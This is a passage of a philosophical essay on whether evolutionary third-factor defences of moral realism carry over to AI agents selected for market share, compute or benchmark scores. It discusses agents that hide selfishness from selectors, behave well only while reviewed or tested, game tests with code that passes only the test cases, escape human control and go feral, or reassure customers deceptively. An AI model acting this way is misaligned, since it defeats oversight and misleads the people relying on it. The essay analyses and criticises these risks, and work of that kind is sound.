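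Lillehammer doubts that the principles can answer the contingency challenge. They are so general that they settle little until we say what the good is, and reasonable people disagree about that, as Sidgwick and Darwin did. Sidgwick also admitted that one's own good can conflict with everyone's, and he ended his main book without finding a way to decide between them. Our basic moral concepts may also be products of human history, which would make the standard less independent than it looks.

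### Is survival good in itself?

How far fitness and value coincide also depends on whether survival is good in itself or only as a means to other goods. Enoch does not try to settle this, since his argument works either way.

There is a fairly strong case that survival is good only because of what it makes possible. If machines keep a man's body alive for ten years after he permanently loses consciousness, he survives, but it is hard to say what good those years do him. For a lame broiler chicken, another week of life may be worse than none. People seem to value staying alive for what they do and feel while they are alive, and for the company of others.

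Our intuitions may not help much in settling how far fitness and value coincide. In *Darwinian Intuitions and the Moral Status of Death*, Vinding urges us to examine moral intuitions in the light of our species' evolutionary history, which may have biased them. An obvious candidate for such bias is the feeling that one's own survival matters, whatever the life is like, since selection would have favoured it in almost any animal capable of it.

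If survival is good only as a means, Enoch's bridge claim holds only where survival brings enough other goods. The claim is plausible for most people, who have friends, projects and pleasures, and are mostly glad to be alive. But selection did not have to produce creatures like that. The philosopher Jeff Behrends also rejects Enoch's version of the reply but keeps its structure. Lutz lists him among those who try to explain the reliability of our moral beliefs without begging the question. Behrends concludes that if realism is correct, it would be remarkable if our normative judgements did not significantly align with the normative facts.

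Wicked creatures raise a different problem, because their survival may be good for them and bad for everyone else. An intelligent species might, for example, live by enslaving and tormenting others. Enoch answers that such creatures do not matter to his argument, as long as survival is good for creatures like us. But a philosopher of that species could use his argument word for word. She could observe that evolution made her people value their survival, add that the survival of creatures like them is good, and conclude that their moral beliefs are roughly true. She would be wrong, but she could not tell this from the argument itself.

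Enoch can say that she is wicked and we are not, but that is a moral judgement, and Street has put moral judgements in doubt. Lutz describes the resulting stand-off, in which sceptics object that third-factor explanations beg the question and some of their opponents reply that there is nothing wrong with doing so here. Those opponents have a point, since we cannot check our eyesight without eventually trusting our eyes. Still, fitness and value do not obviously coincide in our own case. Humans raise broiler chickens for slaughter, and a chicken able to judge whether human survival is good on the whole might well disagree with Enoch.

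### Enoch's answers on luck

Even if survival is good for us, at least as a means, it is a coincidence, as Enoch concedes, that selection favoured something good. In a passage Lutz quotes, Enoch writes that an unexplained correlation between our judgements and the normative truths "may just be too much to believe". But according to Philosophical Disquisitions, he also thinks that philosophical theories compete on their overall plausibility. Some facts may have no explanation, and a theory that leaves one unexplained becomes less plausible without being refuted. His answers are meant to reduce that loss of plausibility.

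Enoch doubts that evolution could have "aimed" at anything other than survival and reproduction, in which case the match between what evolution favours and what is good involved less luck than it seemed. He is partly right, since natural selection by definition favours whatever leaves more copies. But his defence depends on survival being good, and selection does not always favour survival. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and a worker bee usually dies when she stings a mammal. An animal must live long enough to breed, but that alone does not guarantee a long or pleasant life. Evolution had to favour copying, but successful copying need not be good, as the smallpox virus shows. Selection among AI agents raises further problems for Enoch's answer.

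Enoch also argues that he has replaced many coincidences with one. Without his explanation, it would be a separate piece of luck that we are right about pain, about promises and about looking after children. If a student who cannot read the exam paper copies all twenty answers from his neighbour and gets them all right, the only luck needed to explain it is that he sat beside somebody who knew the subject. This is an improvement, but how lucky he was still depends on how many other seats would have served him as well, so Enoch's answer is only as good as his claim that evolution had few other aims available. The improvement also shrinks with every further moral premise that a realist has to add, such as one about what parents owe their own children.

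Finally, Enoch suggests that luck lies behind other abilities that evolution gave us, including mathematics, so morality is no worse off. Philosophical Disquisitions doubts this comparison. The physical world seems to have a mathematical structure, and our ancestors had to deal with that world, so it is not very surprising that our mathematical beliefs fit it. The blog finds it odder that evolution should conform to moral laws, but admits that it cannot say exactly why.

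Sidgwick had made a similar comparison in 1876, arguing that if a long process of development discredited our moral faculty, it would discredit all our faculties, including those we use in higher mathematics. Lillehammer calls this argument powerful but "too good to be true". The worry about moral beliefs is that they could easily have been abominably different, whereas elementary arithmetic and beliefs about ordinary objects would probably have come out the same in far more evolutionary histories, since even people who had evolved like bees would have needed to know how many brothers they had.

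## What it means for an AI agent to be selected for market share, compute or benchmark scores

How far fitness and value coincide among bees or humans depends on how they reproduce and whose help they need. AI agents do not breed, but people copy them, in whole or in part, and copy some far more than others.

### What people copy

An agent has several parts, which people can copy separately. The central part is a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers add a prompt, which gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language, and software that lets it run programs, search the web or pass work to other agents. A company that runs a thousand instances of an agent copies all of these parts. A developer who downloads a model and trains it further on legal documents makes a fine-tuned variant, which keeps most of the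 original. Someone can also copy only a competitor's prompt. In distillation, developers train a new model on an older model's outputs, so the new model can acquire the older one's habits without any of its weights.

Variants of each part can spread at different rates. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users, each with an AI assistant. The users start with different models and different general instructions for them, and those who do badly tend to copy the model and instructions of those who do better. Because this copying is partly random, the mix of assistants never settles completely, but it eventually fluctuates around a stable pattern.

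In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One IBM model had 146 descendants. Of its eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tuned variants and the rest were quantizations, which store the same weights less precisely so they can run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own.

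Models from one family resemble each other more than models picked at random, so traits pass from one to the next. But two fine-tuned variants of the same parent are, on average, more alike than a parent and its variant. If the changes were random, we would expect the opposite, since two sets of changes separate the variants from each other and only one separates each from its parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes come quickly and tend to go in the same direction. They compared labels and documentation, such as licences and supported languages, so their results do not show whether variants inherit traits such as honesty.

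A fine-tuned model can also keep what its parent learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this Lamarckian evolution. They compare it with Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behaviour stays fixed and the population changes only as better-adapted individuals multiply, and with agent-directed evolution, in which agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. In their mathematical model, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution slowest, provided that learning works well enough. Language models also start out with human concepts such as honesty, which they acquire from the writing they train on, according to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*

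Developers help decide which agents get copied by choosing which version to release and which to build on, and customers do so by choosing which product to pay for. Sometimes a program makes the choice based on test results, and nobody looks at the individual cases.

### The three criteria

An agent's market share is the proportion of customers, or of their spending, that it wins. Sales pay for the processors that run more instances of the agent and give its developer a reason to base the next version on it. Rivals also imitate products that sell. On Hugging Face, developers tend to turn models that support many languages into variants that list only English. Of the models that list any language, more than three quarters list English and 4.4% list Chinese, the next most common. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that a large market for English-language products may explain the drift, but they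 counted models, not sales.

Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI systems. An agent succeeds by this criterion if it gains processors that run more copies of it or train its successors. It might earn the money to rent them, or its developer might assign them because the agent looks promising. In September 2026, according to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 formalising and checking it by computer. OpenAI ran so many copies because it thought the work justified using the processors. But it assigned the processors for one job, which falls short of a contest in which agents that gain compute displace agents that don't.

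In an older experiment, Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time inside a closed digital world. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reports that they evolved parasitism, deception and arms races, much as living things do.

A benchmark is a standard test that people use to compare AI systems by score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, uses benchmark scores to select coding agents. It picks an agent from its archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new agent on two sets of programming problems: SWE-bench, which consists of bugs to fix, and Polyglot. Agents that score well are more likely to be picked as parents of new versions. Because the agents are themselves programs, an agent that improves at the tests may also become better at modifying agents. In 2026 Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE²,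 an AI research agent that also rewrites its own code and evaluates the results.

### Criterion, training objective, goal and good

A selection criterion is whatever in fact decides which agents people keep and copy. It is easy to confuse with the training objective, the agent's own goal or what is good. For an agent that handles passengers' complaints for airlines, the selection criterion might be the number of airlines that renew their contracts. The training objective is the score that training adjusts the weights to raise, perhaps the marks that reviewers give the agent's answers. The agent's goal, if it has one, is what it tries to bring about, which might be helping passengers, pleasing reviewers or ending conversations quickly. What is good is presumably that passengers get the refunds they are owed. A charming agent that talked passengers out of valid claims could win renewals and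 high marks and still do harm.

Human goals differ from the criterion by which humans were selected. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, but hardly anyone tries to leave as many as possible. People want food, sex and happy children, and many use contraception. *Instrumental succession* traces many of the differences between people and AI systems to their different histories. Natural selection shaped animals' everyday goals to serve reproduction, while AI systems were engineered, so we should not assume they will behave much as organisms do.

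An agent can also pick up a goal that differs from its training objective. *What goals will AIs have?* lists several hypotheses about what a trained agent will want. It might want the high score itself, or things that went along with high scores during training, such as knowledge or resources. It might want the goals its developers specified, or some distorted version of them. Its behaviour in training may not show which, because very similar behaviour there can lead to radically different results later, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises. For example, two agents handling passengers' complaints might both give every valid refund while their decisions are reviewed, one because it cares about passengers and the other because it cares about its scores. Once the reviews stop, only the agent that cares about passengers still has a reason to pay.

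Some agents are selected by a criterion but have no training objective of their own. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its agents' code but does not change the weights of the language model inside them.

The third-factor reply works only if what selection favours is good and the agents come to value it. Market share, compute or benchmark scores might not be good in the way that survival is. Even if they were, an AI agent selected for them might succeed while wanting something else.

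### Breeding and spread that nobody chooses

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two kinds of selection on AI, much as Darwin's *Origin of Species* distinguishes breeders' choices from natural selection. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criterion and control the copying. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that people do not control. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder case because people chose the tests. Tierra works like an ecosystem, although its designers confined it to a sandbox.

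Market selection is harder to classify, because each airline chooses its complaints agent but no airline chooses what complaints agents in general will be like. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can download and modify a model, the result resembles ecology more than husbandry. A firm may select for docility, and a platform may then select from the firm's models for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders, just as thousands of medieval farmers produced their crop varieties without a central programme and often without meaning to. He adds that no single kind of agent is likely to win everywhere when the people choosing have different tastes. He thinks that if someone breeds an agent to be addictive, we should blame the breeder, as we blame tobacco companies for cigarettes.

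That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the agents will be like. Breeders chose the parents of every broiler chicken, and the birds still went lame, because lameness had little effect on what the breeders measured. To predict an agent's values, knowing which traits affected the choice is more useful than knowing whether somebody made it. The distinction between the two scenarios is also hard to apply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use it until somebody translates it into measurable thresholds.

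### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition is likely to produce selfish AI agents even if nobody wants them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's control over AI, so natural selection may come to dominate its development.
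3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, except in special circumstances that AI development does not provide.
4. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, has no ill will towards the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow both.

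The first premise is easy to defend. Agents differ in their goals and abilities, and people copy some more than others. Later agents also resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse successful designs and data even when they train a model from scratch.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks describes how businesses might hand control to AI agents. A company begins by checking everything its agent does. After a year without mistakes it drops the checks to save money, and later it gives the agent a vague aim and a bank account. Rivals have to follow or lose customers. He thinks competition has already reduced safety somewhat. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, but developers do not fully understand the more capable systems that replaced such programs.

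Whether selection would favour selfish agents depends on which traits would help an agent spread. Being useful would help, but so would merely seeming useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. An agent that has worked its way into a firm's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, and can use them whenever they give it an advantage.

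Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI agents may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make them selfish. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural selection and selection by breeders. Boudry and Friederich agree that this difference has no bearing on whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but think it determines whether AI agents will turn out selfish. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and killed or refused to breed from dogs that bit them. They count a population as domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by this test AI systems are domesticated. This does not make them safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, as people have bred fighting dogs.

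Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about accidents and regulators punish lapses. Security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses, and so more ways to go wrong, and its makers understand it less well. They reply that breeders knew nothing of genes for most of history and still produced tame animals.

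An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where its selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary story, but selfishness could still arise in training, and selection could then favour the agents that hid it best.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. In a passage Boudry quotes, they point out that farmers selected cows for traits such as the taste of their milk, which do not help a cow escape control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which plays far better than humans and is no harder to control. But a chess computer understands nothing except chess, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect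 developers to have strong incentives to build agents that understand their own situation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI can test only how a system behaves, and that such tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting.

The two sides agree about agents that escape human control. Boudry and Friederich call such agents feral and think that many generations of competition for computing time and money would make them selfish and aggressive. Imperfect attempts to destroy them would favour the ones best at surviving, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a catastrophe.

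### Which way selection pushes

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next and does not mention genes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each type leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if types with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δz is the difference in z between a type and its copies, and E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz.

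Suppose three equally common types of agent are honest 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, so that average honesty is 0.70. Buyers cannot tell how honest an agent is, but they like confident promises, so the most honest type leaves 1.0 copies, the middle type 1.2 and the least honest 1.4. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero. The average of w times z is (0.90 + 0.84 + 0.70) / 3, or about 0.813. The average of w times the average of z is 1.2 × 0.70, or 0.84. The covariance is the difference, about −0.027, which divided by 1.2 gives about −0.022. Average honesty falls to about 0.68, although no agent has become less honest. After ten generations at the same rates, it would be about 0.55.

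Now suppose buyers can check honesty and prefer it, so the copying rates reverse. Starting from the same agents, this change in the selection criterion raises average honesty to about 0.72 after one generation and about 0.85 after ten.

The second term covers changes that developers make during copying. If buyers still favoured the dishonest agents, but retraining made every copy three percentage points more honest than its original, average honesty would rise slightly, to about 0.71. In these terms, Hendrycks expects the covariance between fitness and selfishness to be positive, and Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect this while people do the selecting. We cannot work out from the equation who is right, because the answer depends on what buyers, developers and regulators reward.

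Checking helps only if the check measures the right thing. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, each member of a lineage chooses between two actions, and conditions in each generation reward only one of them. If conditions favour the first action 60% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60% of its members choose it. Suppose agents improve themselves against a faulty evaluator that gives its highest score when 90% choose the first action. Their measured performance keeps rising as they approach 90%, and testing more variants only gets them there sooner. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the growth factor of a lineage at 90% is about 27% smaller in a typical generation than the best lineage's. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. It favours whatever spreads, whether or not that is good.

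People can also reward good behaviour directly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose members can either help people or put all their resources into copying themselves. Helping people gives a lineage an advantage if they support that lineage in particular. If they only become more numerous or better able to support AI in general, every lineage may benefit, but only the helpful one has used resources to help them. In the model, people support particular lineages after breakdowns. The members of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once, and people may choose to restore the lineages that have treated them well.

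This advantage disappears if people are too poor at telling helpful agents from the rest, or if agents become good enough at restoring themselves. Punishing unhelpful agents does not reliably fix this, because when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour agents that evade control or only appear to comply. Judging agents also takes effort, and people who don't do it share some of the benefits, so in the model, selection among humans can eliminate those who do.

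## Whether market share, compute or test scores are good in the way survival is

A realist could argue that third-factor defences apply to AI agents unchanged, because people copy the agents that sell well, gain compute or score highly, and switch off the rest. On this view, selection favours survival in AI agents, as it did in our ancestors, and if survival is good, Enoch's bridge claim holds for the agents too.

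This depends on what survives. Suppose an AI agent that handles airline complaints outsells all its rivals. Each conversation runs on a separate instance, which may last four minutes and stop when the passenger hangs up. Higher sales create more instances but don't make any of them last longer. The weights last longer, but they are a file of numbers, and it is hard to see how a file could benefit from being kept. The product may outlast both, since its developer can train a new model on the old one's outputs and sell it under the same name.

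In the human case, the creature that survived and bred was also the one that benefited. The woman who kept away from the cliff edge lived to have more descendants, and living was good for her because she had a life to go on with. Selection among AI agents preserves a design, but only a running instance could benefit, if anything does. Broiler chickens show a similar split, since a breeding line can flourish while the birds do badly.

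An agent's survival might instead be good for other people, as a good doctor's is, but then it is good only because of what the agent does. A program that phones pensioners and talks them out of their savings also survives as long as it makes money. The third-factor reply is meant to start from the claim that survival is good and explain why the survivors' values are roughly right. If the survival of AI agents is good only when they behave well, that explanation is circular.

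Words like "survival" and "success" can make whatever a process selects for sound good. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) describes an imaginary species that expands by squandering resources and destroying its competitors, leaving its environment poorer and less diverse. Many of us would hesitate to call such a species successful, because we judge it by values that do not come from the process that favoured it.

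Evolution has produced consciousness, language and reason. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) calls the inference from this record to a good future the Panglossian view, and points out that the record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it started, intelligent observers would still find themselves on one of the remaining planets, looking back on a long history of progress. Even a reliable trend might not continue in a direction we like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, interviewed in Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, imagines fish of increasing size, each of which creates a bigger one that then eats it. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got as far as itself and still have good reason to stop it there.

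### A test for each criterion

A third-factor reply carries over to AI agents if whatever leads people to keep and copy the agents that make a judgement also helps make that judgement true. As Berker states it, this factor can differ between judgements, so an agent could be right about some things and wrong about others.

Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, use the belief that feeding one's children is good to explain the third-factor reply before criticising it. Food keeps children alive, and would have done so in any circumstances much like ours. So if survival is good, feeding them is good in all of those circumstances. Parents in those circumstances who thought it good would have fed their children and left more descendants, so we would still have believed it. The belief could not easily have been wrong, which is what philosophers mean by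 calling it safe.

An agent that sells washing machines might believe that it is good to sell every customer an extended warranty. Agents with this belief sell more warranties, and would in any similar circumstances, so the belief spreads. But the warranty is good for the customer only if the machine is likely to break down and the price is fair. If the factory had used better bearings, the belief would have been false, but the agents would still have held it. The belief is therefore not safe, even if it happens to be true. The reply depends on how closely what gets agents copied is tied to what makes their judgements true.

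### Market share

Market share is the most promising of the three criteria, because people mostly pay for what they want and often want what is good for them. Suppose farmers buy an agent that recognises crop diseases from photographs, and it judges that blurred photographs are worth checking twice. Checking twice saves harvests, which explains both why farmers renew their subscriptions and why the judgement is true. The saved harvest is therefore the kind of third factor that Berker's form of the reply requires.

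Sales track benefit under certain conditions, and the first to fail is usually the buyer's ability to judge the product. Someone who asks an agent to recommend a restaurant knows by the end of the evening whether the advice was good, but someone who asks it how to invest a pension may not know for thirty years, and will meanwhile judge the agent by how clearly and confidently it talks. A patient who asks about a lump may prefer the agent that tells her not to worry, give it five stars, and never learn that another agent would have sent her to a doctor in time.

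Brosnan's probabilities can be used to show how much this can weaken a third-factor defence. For the belief that one ought to reassure customers, we can reuse the invented figures from the cooperation example, replacing "helps the group" with "helps the agent to sell". Where customers can judge the advice, reassurance that sells is usually justified, so, as before, agents are more likely to hold the belief if it is true (58%) than if it is false (40%).

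Where customers cannot judge the advice, reassurance may sell best when there is something to hide. If the earlier figures are reversed, so that the belief has a 40% chance of being true when it helps and a 70% chance when it does not, agents have about a 42% chance of holding the belief if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. That successful agents hold the belief is now evidence against it. The two cases differ only in what the customers can see, not in how the agents reason.

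Buyers must also be able to leave. A hospital that has spent two years moving its records into one agent's format will probably keep the agent even if it becomes careless or expensive, because moving the records again would be worse than putting up with it. An agent that gained market share by being useful can therefore keep it for years because it is hard to replace. Similarly, a lonely man may go on paying for a companion agent that discourages him from seeing his friends, because he is fond of it.

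Even buyers who know everything and can leave at any time may choose an agent that does harm, if the harm falls on other people. Suppose one tax agent saves each client £400 by claiming every allowance the client is entitled to. Another saves them a further £300 by inventing expenses that the tax office rarely checks, and other taxpayers have to make up the £300. Clients who care only about their own bill will choose the dishonest agent, and the better they understand the two agents, the more reliably they will choose it. Leaded petrol sold well for decades because it stopped engines from knocking, though lead from it got into the blood of people who didn't buy it, including children. Similarly, the airline pays for the complaints agent, and passengers lose the refunds it withholds.

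Carlsmith adds in the Forethought interview that markets respond to people's needs in proportion to their wealth. A cure for baldness may sell better than a cure for a disease that kills very poor children. This will matter much more if competition leaves people with a small share of the world's wealth. Businesses run by AI agents might then trade mainly with one another, and an agent could win most of the market without any person being better off. He also observes that capitalism restricts competition with many rules, beginning with limits on violence, so its past successes do not show what less restricted competition would bring.

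Governments can make these conditions hold more often. They can require firms to publish test results, make records easy to move and fine people who file false tax claims. Market share then becomes a better guide to benefit, as it did for airlines once safety failures became expensive. But the match between success and value then exists because people with moral views arranged it, whereas food keeps children alive without anyone arranging it. An agent selected in a well-regulated market may well end up with better values than one selected in a lawless market, but the regulators' moral judgement will be part of the explanation.

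### Compute

Compute is useful for almost anything. A hospital can use it to read scans, and a criminal gang can use it to break into the hospital's records. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He also argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, because those means help achieve most goals. An agent that is good at gaining compute might therefore want to cure malaria or to fill the world with advertisements. We can infer from its success that it is capable, but we can infer very little about its final goals.

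Enoch allowed that survival might be good only because it makes other goods possible. A person who survives usually goes on to live an ordinary human life, with its friends, meals and projects, and we have independent reasons to think such lives are mostly good. Compute might also be good because of what it makes possible, but that depends on what the agent wants. Compute is good if the agent's values are good, but the third-factor reply was meant to explain why those values would be good. Brosnan's bridge claim has the same problem, because processors promote well-being only when whoever controls them uses them for that.

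Selection for compute may also favour some values over others. Suppose two lineages of agents begin with equal numbers of processors. One uses all its processors to earn money for more, and doubles its holdings every year. The other uses a tenth of its processors for medical research, so it grows by 90% a year. The medical lineage's share falls from a half to about 26% after twenty years and about 7% after fifty, even though its holdings are still growing quickly. Bostrom distinguishes being outcompeted in this sense, where a group's share of the world's wealth shrinks, from dying out. He thinks that even the shrinking share would be a disaster, because the resources would have done more good if others had controlled them.

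The medical lineage could copy its rival, spending nothing on research for fifty years, and then use all its processors for medicine. If agents with good values can always imitate the most successful strategy and use what they gain for good ends, competition need not favour bad values. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may be false. During the delay, people will die of diseases that the lineage could have cured. The fastest way to grow may also involve fraud or the exploitation of workers, which an agent with good values will not copy, or will copy only by doing things it considers very bad.

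He calls the extreme case "locust" values. An agent with such values wants only growth and consumption, for their own sake. Suppose that wastefully burning up a galaxy would let the agent reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to live in the galaxy, or use it for anything else, would find this senseless, but the agent would do it and lose nothing it cared about.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from competition that leaves everyone worse off. In an arms race, two countries buy weapons that neither wants for its own sake, and both would be better off if they agreed to stop. He is fairly hopeful that better ways of making and checking promises will solve many problems of this kind, because nobody involved wants them. If two firms' agents waste half their processors on outbidding each other, the firms have a reason to agree to stop. An agent that values growth for its own sake has no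 such reason, so those who dislike the race must either stop it from becoming powerful or lose ground to it.

An arms race that both countries regret does not have to corrupt anyone's moral beliefs, since both may know that the weapons are a waste. Competition that selects against good values is worse for the third-factor reply, because selection then acts on the values themselves. Agents that believe growth justifies any sacrifice will be the ones that multiply. The factor that explains why this belief spreads is the faster growth it leads to, which does nothing to make the belief true.

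Carlsmith has reservations about the word "locust" because he thinks it encourages people to see a whole class of possible agents as pests. He would prefer to include them in any possible bargain. He also doesn't expect the winners to be mindless, since they would have to build excellent spaceships and understand the universe very well. Whether a world run by such minds would be bad depends partly on whether they are conscious. But even if their lives were good, their success at gaining compute would not make it true, as they believe, that growth is worth pursuing whatever the consequences.

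### Test scores

A test score is valuable because of what it indicates. An examiner cannot watch a student practise medicine for forty years, so she sets an exam and hopes that students who pass will make good doctors. This works reasonably well as long as nobody tries too hard to pass without becoming good at medicine. Once schools compete on exam results, some drill their students on old papers, and scores rise faster than medical skill.

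The effect can be large even if nobody cheats. Suppose an agent's score is the sum of its general ability and a knack for the test, such as familiarity with how its questions are worded. Suppose also that, among 1,000 agents, the two vary independently along bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest scorer will typically be about 46 points above the average, and about 23 of those points will come from ability. Now suppose developers tune their agents to the test in different ways, which raises the standard deviation of the knack to 30 points while ability varies as before. The highest scorer will typically be about 102 points above the average, but only about 10 of those points will come from ability.

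An agent selected by such a test might come to believe that whatever passes the test is worth doing. If a repaired program is tested on twenty examples, this belief could lead the agent to write code that handles only those twenty, which is bad work. High scores explain why the belief spreads, but they are only weakly connected to anything that would make it true.

Even if a test measured ability perfectly, a high score would not always be good, because ability, like compute, can serve good or bad ends. The agent with the best understanding of chemistry could design medicines or poisons. Most tests also don't measure whether an agent makes people better off. A programming benchmark counts repaired bugs, and the score is the same whether the program schedules vaccinations or sends spam. Caring about the difference would not raise an agent's score, so this kind of selection would not encourage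 that concern, and would discourage it only if acting on it took time that the agent could spend on the next bug.

Developers could also test for honesty or kindness directly and select the agents that do best. This criterion is as close to goodness as they can make it, but explaining why it is good still relies on their own moral judgement. An agent that can tell when it is being tested can also pass by being kind only during tests.

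### AI agents that enjoy their work

Skarsaune's reply doesn't depend on any particular thing being good, so it extends to these new selection criteria better than Enoch's does. Suppose an AI agent can feel, and selection has made it enjoy closing sales. By P, his claim that pleasure is usually good for the one who feels it, closing a sale is good for the agent, and the agent is right to think so. The same would be true of an agent that enjoyed acquiring processors or solving test problems. Skarsaune leaves aside how economic pressures shape moral beliefs, so applying his reply to agents selected by a market goes beyond what he claims.

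This defence requires AI agents that can feel. Carlsmith argues that nothing about their material rules this out. In his thought experiment, you discover that your brain is a computer made of gold, and someone rebuilds it in silver so that it runs in exactly the same way. You would behave as you did before. If the parts were replaced one at a time, you would notice nothing, and your inward check that you were conscious would not depend on the gold at any step. He concludes that the silver brain would be conscious if the gold one was. He is less sure about living brains, which may not be computers in this sense, and which may depend so closely on their own chemistry that nobody could swap the parts one by one. The argument shows at most that a machine could be conscious, not that any particular AI agent is.

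The reply also requires the agent's beliefs about its own good to come from what it enjoys. In people they largely do, since we believe that food is good partly because we have eaten it. A language model learns to talk about what is good from human writing, before it has done anything. When Carlsmith asked the language model Claude about its favourite fruits, it gave sensible answers and ranked mango highly, though it has never tasted one. Even a model that could feel might repeat what people say about their pleasures, or say that it loves unpleasant work because customers like to hear this. Its stated beliefs about its own good could then be false even though P is true.

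P implies nothing about duties to others. This matters more for AI agents than for humans, because humans had other sources for their beliefs about duty. If only Skarsaune's version carried over to AI, we could expect sentient agents to judge their own interests well, but that would give little reassurance to anyone whose interests conflicted with theirs.

Selection may also favour agents that feel nothing. Bostrom imagines a future in which people can make computer copies of their minds, called uploads, and can split off and trade the modules that make them up. An upload that hires a module for arithmetic no longer needs to know arithmetic, and it can go on to hire modules for language and eventually for making its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves lose out over time to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich and technically brilliant society in which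 nobody feels anything, which Bostrom calls an uninhabited society. He objects to machines without experiences or welfare replacing biological humans, but not to machines replacing them as such.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the agents remain conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. On Skarsaune's account, this work would be good for them if selection made them enjoy it, however bleak it looks to us. But selection might just as well motivate them through dread. They would then believe that slacking is bad for them because it hurts, and given P, this belief would be true too. Skarsaune's reply concerns only whether the agents' beliefs about their lives would be correct, so it doesn't address Bostrom's worry about how good those lives would be.

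Nobody knows whether selection for market share, compute or benchmark scores would preserve consciousness in AI agents. Carlsmith compares good things that do not help anyone to win, such as joy and leisure, with the holidays that a demanding firm allows its staff. The firm gives just enough to keep them productive, and would give none if it could build workers who didn't need them. If feeling is a by-product of any mind clever enough to reflect on itself, selection for clever agents would preserve it. If a design that needs fewer resources does the same work without feeling, selection by any of the three criteria would favour that design.

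Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as displays, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy peacock can grow and maintain. He thinks this is possible but not something to rely on. Agents that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect an agent's abilities directly, using fewer resources than any display would need to reveal them.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that the market would preserve conscious minds, even though people who care about them could pay to keep them in existence. Unfeeling agents might become powerful enough to rob the others or influence the laws in their own favour. The minds worth protecting might gradually change their preferences or have offspring with different ones. A future with such minds is also a public good. A million people may want it, but each can see that their own contribution would make almost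 no difference, so they all spend their money on something else. He suggests taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds with worthwhile lives, which would in effect change the selection criterion. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he thinks only an authority with no outside competitors could keep it up.

### AI agents that believe they have rights

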